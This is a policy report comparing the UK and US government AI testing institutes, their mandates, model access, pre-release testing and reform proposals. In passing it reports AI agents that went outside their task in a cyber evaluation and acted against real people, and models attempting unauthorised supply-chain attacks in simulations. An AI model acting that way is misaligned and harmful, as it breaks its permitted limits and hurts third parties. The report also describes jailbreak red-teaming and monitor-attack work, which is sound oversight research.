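# Should government AI safety institutes be strengthened or replaced? Mandates, staffing and testing authority compared

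## What government AI testing institutes are and how they test a model before release

A government AI testing institute is a public body that examines frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for abilities and weaknesses that could lead to serious harm. Much of its work is pre-release testing, in which people outside the developer examine a model before customers or the public can use it. The two best-known institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and a smaller body in the US Commerce Department that has been renamed twice ("the US center" in this report). Both depend on developers agreeing to give them access.

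### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023 most governments knew little about frontier models beyond what the companies chose to tell them. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), later wrote that he found only one AI researcher in the country's science department when he arrived in June 2023 (AI Security Institute, 2024). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street the same year. He recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of progress had surprised even them.

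The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) made the case for a public institute. It said that companies did most of the testing of their own advanced models, with no common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It also argued that tests bearing on national security need sensitive knowledge that only a state holds, and that a government would struggle to regulate well a technology it did not understand. Only the need for sensitive knowledge requires a state body in particular. Any competent outsider could check a company's results, which leaves room for proposals to use private auditors.

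At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies reached a loose understanding in a session on testing. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they acknowledged that developers and governments share a responsibility to assess the risks of new models both before and after deployment. Governments would "plan to" share results with other countries where a model was due to be released, when they could do so safely.

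In the Bletchley statement, the companies recognised the importance of collaborating on tests, but none of them promised to hand anything over. Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, later described it as an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute. *MPs on AI* (Rowe, 2024) reported that his committee wanted ministers to name any developer that had refused. The UK government was more careful in its own summary, writing that companies would no longer be solely responsible for judging whether a model is safe.

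Other countries followed quickly. The US set up its institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US formed an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later the members removed "safety" from its name and made the UK its coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The network works mainly on testing methods. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, which covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full ability and make results comparable.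 China and India have similar institutes, according to The New York Times, but do not belong to the network.

### A pre-release test, step by step

Testing starts with an agreement between an institute and a developer, usually a memorandum of understanding. The US center signed its first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. They set out a framework for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. All of this access is voluntary, so the developer may limit or withdraw it. If access were compulsory, a public body could demand a model, its documents or its staff by law, with a penalty for refusal. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no such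 power. In autumn 2026, a White House request to developers interrupted AISI's early access for 17 days.

An institute cannot test every model, so it has to choose which ones to test. The AI Safety Institute (2024) said it chose models by estimated risk, based on the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be. An institute also has to choose when to test. A test shortly before release may come well after the developer has started using the model inside the company, which is called internal deployment.

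How much testers can learn depends on how much access the developer gives them. With the least access, they use the same interface as customers and test the model with its safeguards in place, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans. A version without safeguards, which companies call "helpful-only", answers requests that the public version would refuse, so testers can see what the model is able to do. Internal documents and tools let them learn more. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what AISI received for one round of work on biological misuse: helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards, the company's internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for abuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that AISI could test the others separately. Developers frequently give the US center models with reduced or removed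 safeguards as well, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. However, The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained.

Once testers have access to a model, they run capability tests, which measure what it can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in October 2024, describes the main methods. Automated question sets are quick and broad. In agent tasks, testers give the model software tools and let it take many steps towards a goal. In expert red teaming, specialists test how much harmful help they can get from the model. Human uplift studies compare people using the model with people using only existing tools, such as a search engine. AISI arranged these methods in tiers. The automated tests take up to two weeks, including quality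 checks and a report. A worrying result leads to one or two weeks of manual work, and the deepest studies take several weeks more.

The joint UK–US test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 shows the procedure in unusual detail, though the model is now old. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) first tried their tests on a small development set of tasks and checked the results for faults that might have held the model back. They corrected faults in the prompts and test environments, ran the full set, found more bugs, fixed those and ran everything again. One US test used 40 hacking puzzles from public competitions, in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text by exploiting weaknesses in a computer system or its encryption. The model had ten attempts at each puzzle and up to 100 messages per attempt. It solved 45% of the puzzles at least once, against 35% for the best comparison model. The testers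 warned that such scores may be too low because they had limited time, spent far less than a human expert would have cost, and tested an early version that had trouble using its tools.

The hardest cyber test at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is now a whole simulated company network. Its builders planted no deliberate weaknesses and put the design through a security review. Two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both found a way through it, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result doesn't show what a customer could get them to do.

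Tests at this level can go wrong. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had gone well outside their task during a cyber evaluation and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

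Safeguard tests check whether a hostile user could access the abilities found in capability tests. Red teamers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that make a model answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a range of such requests. The New York Times watched AISI staff ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused at first but gave them a recipe after they sent it thousands of automated prompts. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

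The institutes send their findings to the company, which can fix the problems and resubmit the system for testing. According to OpenAI, AISI delivered more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025, and the two met roughly every week. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered so many alerts that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding. The US center found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. These are OpenAI's own examples of successful cooperation, so they are good evidence that the process can work but weak evidence of how often it does.

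The public sees only some of the test results, and later than the developer does. OpenAI had the o1 findings before it released the model on 5 December 2024. NIST published them on 18 December in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, but AISI chose not to publish its biology results. AISI also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the test. It still publishes evaluations of named models, and its *Updates on AISI's work* lists several from 2026. The US center has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

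The developer then decides whether to release the model, and the test results do not bind that decision. AISI disclaimed responsibility for release decisions from the start and said it would not designate any system "safe". The o1 report similarly warns readers not to take its results as a sign that the model is fit for release.

### Five jobs under one name

Calls to "strengthen" an institute can mean different things, because the debate conflates five jobs that a government could give to five separate bodies.

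Research means finding out how models behave and how to measure it, as in AISI's large study of how chatbots persuade people. Testing applies such methods to a particular model, often against a deadline. Writing standards means setting out how everyone should test, or what a model should achieve. The international network's guidance is a modest, non-binding example. Advising ministers means telling them what the findings imply. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page makes this central to AISI's mission, which is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister.

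Enforcing rules is a different kind of task because it means making a company do what it does not want to do. A regulator is a public body that can set or apply binding rules and penalise those who break them. Under licensing, a company may not release a model until a public body has approved it. A power to stop is the wider legal authority to delay, restrict or end a model's training, release or use. In AISI's founding document, the UK government ruled out making it a regulator.

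Government testers must ask frontier AI developers for their models. In the US car industry, by contrast, a single road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, according to ABC News.

### The example release

An invented case helps compare proposals for changing this. A US developer plans to release a new model in 30 days. The developer's own tests show that the model can break into company networks with little human help, but the developer considers its safeguards sufficient. On day 12, government testers report that the safeguards fail. The developer disagrees and still wants to release the model on schedule.

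Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability. One way a model can reach that level is by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI later reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for an earlier model. One could read that as a large improvement, or as about one request in twelve getting past the model's refusals, leaving only the other protections to stop it.

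The two sides can disagree in good faith. The developer can object that the testers had help no criminal would have, such as inside knowledge of the safeguards and immunity from account bans, as OpenAI did about some of the failures AISI found in 2025. The testers can answer that they had 12 days, while attackers will have months and will find tricks that the testers missed. The remaining 18 days may or may not be enough for a repair. OpenAI took a day to fix the two flaws that the US center found, but its work with AISI on biological safeguards ran from May to August.

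Every proposal has to answer four questions about this case:

- Who must hand over what: the public version, a version without safeguards, internal documents, access to staff?
- Who sees the testers' result, and when?
- Who may delay the release, and on what grounds?
- What follows if the developer refuses, either to give access or to wait?

Under voluntary arrangements, the developer gives the testers what it has agreed to share. The results go to the developer, the testers and any officials the testers inform. Only the developer can delay the release, and it faces no legal penalty for refusing, though it may face political pressure.

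Some reformers would keep most of the institute's current arrangements but give it more money and codify it, meaning write it into law so that a minister or president cannot close or redirect it alone. Others would give it compulsory access, put a new regulator beside it, or move testing to national security agencies. A further group would leave much of the checking to outside auditors, which are non-government organisations that examine a developer's safety claims and are paid by the developer, the state or a third party.

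## The UK and US institutes compared: mandate, legal standing and testing authority

Most of these proposals would change the institutes' legal standing, which is weak in both countries. Neither Parliament nor Congress has passed a law establishing its country's institute. A minister set up AISI by publishing a policy paper. The US center exists by decision of the commerce secretary, inside an agency with much older duties. The two institutes' official purposes have diverged since 2025, although their testers still work together.

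### AISI's mandate and its move to the Cabinet Office

Michelle Donelan, then UK science secretary, presented AISI's mandate to Parliament in November 2023 as a command paper, a government policy document that requires no vote and creates no legal powers. The paper gave the institute three functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between government, companies, academics and other countries. The exchange of information was to be voluntary. The government hoped that the tests would give early warning of the worst risks, but accepted that they might not be able to show that a model's safeguards work.

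AISI was to test whether AI systems could be misused, for example to help with cyberattacks or weapons, and whether they could cause harm to society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy. It would also test their safeguards and look for signs that people might lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, the government announced a new team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office, and promised closer work with the defence ministry's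 laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security.

The AI Security Institute's work narrowed less than its new name suggests. Loss of control is still on its agenda, and human influence is still one of its research areas. Since the renaming, it has published studies of what chatbots tell voters and how they flatter users. However, it no longer includes bias and discrimination among the examples it gives of its research.

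AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when a new prime minister broke up the department. DSIT's work went to the business department, the culture department and the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, dated 22 July, also announced an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, with a prime ministerial adviser. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, moved to the Cabinet Office too, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*.

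The move put AISI closer to the prime minister. It required no change in the law, because the institute's place in government isn't set by law, and a prime minister could shrink or close it in much the same way.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to models through agreements, several of which cover more than testing. AISI described its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere as part of broader memorandums between those companies and the UK government, each including a commitment to work with AISI. Such memorandums record what the two sides intend but are not normally legally binding. A separate research partnership with Google DeepMind, from December 2025, provides for shared data and joint publications. A May 2026 agreement with Microsoft covers testing of dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

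In 2023 the government promised that AISI would "appropriately share" its findings with policymakers, regulators, companies, other countries and the public. That wording is vague. AISI can hold back whatever it considers unsafe to release, and no law protects its decision to publish if a minister or a developer objects.

In practice, the AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a great deal. It posted about forty research notes and announcements between February and October 2026, including some that were awkward for the institute. The cyber test that went wrong in August involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). In October, AISI published an investigation of why one of those models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by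 tampering with software the target relies on.

### The US center under three names

Under President Biden, the US center was called the AI Safety Institute and focused on safety. It drafted guidelines for developers and co-hosted the first meeting of the international network in San Francisco. With its British counterpart, it tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Companies had promised the administration "safe, secure, and transparent development", according to ABC News, and they shared the details with the institute.

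In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That change went well beyond the name. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave the center five focus areas:

- spreading AI through the US economy
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting secure deployment
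- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only secure deployment clearly overlaps with the Biden-era institute's job. The rest mainly concern selling and defending American AI.

The US institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name follows a September 2026 presidential order that made "super intelligence" the federal government's term for AI (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). This second renaming seems to have changed the center's vocabulary more than its work.

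According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is now industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. The tests focus on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given are cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Loss of control, which AISI has studied from the start, is not listed, though "demonstrable" may cover it now that agents have caused real incidents.

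The center must also assess foreign systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and measure how the United States compares with its competitors. It helps industry write voluntary standards and works on test methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Abroad, it must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help secure US dominance of international standards. AISI has no comparable duty to promote British AI companies. A tester with that duty could still report flaws honestly, but it has a reason to worry about how its reports will affect sales.

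Officially, the center is still part of NIST, in the Commerce Department, although two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, the center also helps evaluate AI systems during procurement. An agency can decline to buy a model that tests badly, but that doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

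It is less clear what the center may publish. ABC News reported that in August Congress began asking why reports on how safely certain systems performed no longer appeared. But under its newest name, the center has issued practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps a user do harm. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. NIST's list of the center's work also includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August.

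The center still publishes methods and some material on Chinese models, but the latest report on a single American model in NIST's list is the o1 evaluation of December 2024.

### What AISI has tested

DSIT (2026) said in its last annual report, in July 2026, that UK AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of these tests and was its first public account of how capabilities were changing across the field.

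AISI's evaluations of single models have mostly concerned cyberattacks. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI also tests what models do without being asked. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It has also examined several Claude models for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what their developers intended. Another team attacks the monitoring systems that AI companies use on their own agents, which gives AISI some insight into how companies use AI internally as well as into their products.

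It is less clear how much of this led to repairs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but that count doesn't measure how many were fixed. The best-documented repairs are still those OpenAI described in 2025, which it made after reports from both institutes. AISI continues to find flaws, and in February 2026 it published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

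### What the US center has found in Chinese models

Most of the center's recent public reports cover Chinese open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can run a copy. The center can therefore test such a model without anyone's permission and without revealing a company's secrets. This probably helps explain why these reports are public when reports on American models are not.

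The center evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025. That November the center, then called CAISI, judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable model from a Chinese developer at the time of its release, but less capable than the leading American models. In April 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

The center's fullest 2026 assessment is probably the 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), finished on 8 July, three weeks after the model came out. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber tests the model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The model seemed harder to hijack or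 jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because, as CAISI (2026) pointed out, anyone running their own copy can get around the safeguards.

AISI reached a similar estimate in its own tests. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured that gap at six to ten months.

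In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Moonshot AI had put it online on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported the results on 23 July. The institutes could run only some of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

One of these, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most cyber-capable models reached it in 20 cases on average.

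The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most cyber-capable US models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models completed it in six and seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had been given access and told to attack. They cautioned that the test network had no defenders and that its builders had included a path for the attacker to find. The American models also ran with their safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

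This gave both governments a useful warning four days before the weights were due. It gave neither institute any way to delay them.

### What neither institute can do

Neither institute's own mandate lets it block a release or compel a developer to hand over a model. Both can ask for access, test what they receive and report what they find.

MPs pressed Narayan on this in July 2026, while he was still at the science department. Charlie Maynard objected that Britain was relying on the goodwill of others (Business and Trade Committee hearing transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He pointed out that AISI had been unable to verify how well the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, and that it had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from a shortened testing period. When Maynard said that Britain could not stop such models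 from being released, Narayan agreed: "We cannot stop those models".

Narayan argued that the voluntary system works. He denied that the tests had been inadequate and offered to give the committee more detail. He said AISI had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that no other country outside the United States had access to those companies' closed models before release. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had secured such access by statute either. He said Britain had it because the companies valued AISI's staff and skills, and he wanted anyone proposing a different method to show that it would do better. He did not rule out a legal footing later. He also doubted that stopping releases was practical when capable Chinese models were spreading freely, a concern consistent with the short gaps both institutes have measured.

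This argument from results is fair, but it depends on the results lasting. Narayan himself called the access "very tenuous". In September the White House asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to the Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. AISI had done nothing to lose the companies' confidence. Its skills did not protect it from another government's request, although they may have helped it regain access 17 days later.

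The same episode shows that the White House could hold up a foreign government's tests just by asking, a kind of influence that is not in the US center's list of tasks. A company might well delay a release if the White House asked. But that influence would be the president's, and the center could not count on it in a dispute of its own.

By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The announcement also says that ministers are considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules around it should cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. The government might learn more from such reports about what has gone wrong, but they would not give AISI a right to see a model before release.

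Most of the smaller national institutes are also part of a ministry, a public agency or a university. South Korea launched its institute in 2024 inside a state research body, but it is the exception on legal basis because its AI framework act, in force since January 2026, provides for an AI safety institute under the science minister. A basis in law does not by itself give an institute powers over companies, and Narayan's account of who has access by statute still applies. The EU's AI Office is a different kind of body because it enforces a law. For the eight smaller institutes, the table's entries on legal basis describe how each began, with South Korea's later act added, and its entries on access follow what Narayan told MPs in July 2026.

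| Body | Legal basis | Access to models | Right to publish | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Policy paper of 2023; no statute; in the Cabinet Office since July 2026 | Voluntary agreements | Publishes by choice; no legal protection | None |
| US center | Commerce secretary's decision; no founding statute; part of NIST | Voluntary agreements; unclassified tests | Publishes by choice; no recent reports on single US models | None |
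| Japan | Set up in 2024 inside a government IT agency | No early access to closed US models | Issues its own guidance | None |
| South Korea | Set up in 2024 inside a state research institute; covered by the AI framework act since January 2026 | No early access to closed US models | Joint guidance through the network | None |
| Singapore | University research centre, named as the national institute in 2024 | No early access to closed US models | Joint guidance through the network | None |
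| Canada | Set up in 2024 inside the industry ministry | No early access to closed US models | Joint guidance through the network | None |
| Australia | Announced in 2025 inside the industry department | No early access to closed US models | Joint guidance through the network | None |
| India | Government programme of 2025, run through partner institutions | No early access to closed US models | Outside the network | None |
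| France | Grouping of existing public bodies, formed in 2025 | No early access to closed US models | Joint guidance through the network | None |
| China | Association of existing research bodies, formed in 2025 | No early access to closed US models | Outside the network | None |

These institutes mostly work on methods and guidance. Japan AISI, for example, has published a framework for responding to AI incidents. It is based on the assumption that some incidents are inevitable, and focuses on whether operators can see what a system is doing and contain it. Several institutes have ties to AISI that could give them its findings without access to the models themselves. Australia's institute agreed in May 2026 to share research results with AISI, and Canada's has been a partner since 2024.

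### The example release under present UK practice

The US developer in the example has a model that can break into company networks and is due for release in 30 days. If the developer has an agreement with the UK, AISI asks for early access. Ideally, AISI would get a version without safeguards and details of how the safeguards work. The developer may agree, or may offer only the version that customers will get. If the White House repeated its September request and the hold again lasted 17 days, AISI would have nothing to test until day 18, so it would have no finding on day 12.

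Suppose access goes smoothly and AISI reports on day 12 that the safeguards fail. AISI tells the developer first, because only the developer can fix them. It also tells ministers, as well as the security agencies and the NCSC, with which it already shares what it learns. The developer replies that AISI's attack was unrealistic and keeps to its release date.

Ministers can telephone the company. In October Narayan told developers in general, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This was an appeal, and a developer that believes its risks are under control can agree with it and release anyway. AISI could go public before day 30, since its mandate doesn't forbid that, but the details might help attackers, and the company might be slower to share its next model. The most useful thing the government could do in the remaining 18 days is probably to have the NCSC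 warn hospitals, utilities and other likely targets, and help them close the weaknesses that the model is good at finding.

On day 30 the model goes on sale in Britain and elsewhere. AISI's findings may appear in the developer's safety document or in a later AISI post. The developer faces no penalty for releasing the model, and would have faced none for refusing AISI access on day one. If it had refused, nobody in the British government would have known that the safeguards failed.

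## The case for more money and a founding law, without regulatory powers

The least disruptive proposal would keep the institutes' current job, give them more money for it and establish them in law. Its supporters argue that testing depends on developers' trust. A developer exposes its product's weakest points when it gives testers a model without safeguards, prototypes of its filters and hours of its engineers' time. It does this because the testers report flaws it can fix before release and can't use what they learn to fine it or block the sale. If they could, the company's lawyers would start deciding what the testers saw. Supporters conclude that a government that also wants to punish developers should give that job to another body.

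This argument depends on testers getting more through cooperation than they would through compulsion, not on trust in AI companies. There is some support for it, since the US center reached agreements with five leading developers without a law behind it. But Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the center announced the latest three a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. The companies may have cooperated partly to avoid stricter requirements.

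Comparing the two institutes gives the proposal better support. Neither has power over developers, so the difference in their results must come from something other than regulatory power. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had almost six times the US center's funding and more than three times its staff. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several flaws that AISI had found and none that the center had. AISI also has closer ties to the top of its government, so money may not be the whole explanation.

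### OpenAI and the UK ministers

OpenAI made the best-known call for this option. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington in the first week of June 2026, days after President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit models for voluntary government testing for up to 30 days before full release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, summed up Altman's pitch as one for "capacity to evaluate models rather than authority to block them". Altman wanted Congress to spend more on testing at the Commerce Department, add scientists who understand cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security, and reject any requirement for federal approval before a launch.

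OpenAI's policy paper *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for strengthening the center as the federal government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety". This partly disagreed with the White House, which had put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, argued that the center already had the "sophisticated testing" the job needed and a close relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI's later post, *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, added that no single state could match the expertise, resources and access that such testing requires.

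Altman wanted developers to stay free to leave a model unchanged after a bad test result, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that position. Rozen noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that federal requirements could hurt its profits by slowing its releases. This interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

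OpenAI, the most prominent supporter of this option, now wants more than it offers. Its position was never purely voluntary. *OpenAI offers a new policy blueprint*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes a reader who noticed that OpenAI's paper asked for mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by the center. A developer would have to submit its model, but the government could not block its release. By September, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national rules with "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, and it had backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require outside audits.

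UK ministers took a similar line in 2025, mostly by deflecting questions. In July an MP asked whether the science secretary planned to give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, replied that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by expert regulators. In October a member of the Lords asked about binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, described AISI as committed to "rigorous, scientific research" and again pointed to existing regulators. Neither minister said yes or no, and the government has since begun to reconsider legal powers.

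Regulating AI at the point of use makes sense for a model that reads hospital scans, because a health regulator can check how well it does that. It makes much less sense for a model that breaks into company networks, because the person using it is a criminal, whom no sector regulator supervises.

### Obernolte's bill to codify the US center

The most developed version of this option is a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. He sponsored an earlier bill to establish the institute in law in 2024, and promised to try again after President Trump's repeal of the Biden order put the institute's future in doubt (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*). Obernolte introduced the new bill, H.R. 9363, on 18 June 2026. His co-sponsors included the Democrat Valerie Foushee and Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the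 House Science Committee. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week later.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the body would become the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name, and would stay inside NIST. It would have to:

- evaluate frontier systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries
- improve defences against jailbreaks, data leaks, tampering and supply-chain attacks
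- help write voluntary standards, after consulting developers, and check whether companies adopt them
- compare American AI capabilities with those of foreign adversaries
- publish, within 180 days, a definition of the systems it covers, based on what they can do

Agreements with developers would remain voluntary, but they could cover classified tests as well as the unclassified ones the center leads now. According to the House Science Committee, members added standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their outputs, and tracking of AI systems that do AI research on their own during committee consideration. Tracking these systems would bring the center a little closer to AISI's work on loss of control.

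The director would have no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority. Babin presented this as a strength, saying in the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* that the bill preserves NIST's non-regulatory role. A less noticed clause would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a developer shares with the center to regulate the developer's related activities. This complicates any plan to leave enforcement to other bodies, because they would have to discover problems themselves. The wording does not make clear whether the ban covers the center's own test results or only the information the developer provided.

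Money was the main point the committee left unsettled. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress gave the center $10 million in fiscal 2026, but Transformer puts its resources that year at about $15 million because it also had part of a government loan. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He said nobody could yet know the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's sources instead cited a House rule that stops a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Both reasons may have applied. The bill would only authorise the money, so Congress would still have to appropriate it each year.

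Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on technical experts. The bill lets the commerce secretary hire up to 15 of them outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. The cap doesn't limit the center's total staff, because it could still hire others on ordinary terms.

A larger budget has plenty of support. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a July hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million. Obernolte had already included that figure in the Great American AI Act, a broader draft he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan.

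But the bill has stalled. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the bill has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### What a founding law would protect

A founding law would mainly protect the center from abolition. Under the bill, a commerce secretary could no longer close the center or drop its listed tasks without asking Congress. Transformer argues that this stability might also help it attract talent. But the protection would end five years after enactment, when the whole section expires.

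The bill would do less to prevent the interference the center experienced in 2026. In April the White House removed its new leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. The bill would let the commerce secretary appoint the director, with no fixed term or protection from dismissal, so the same thing could happen again.

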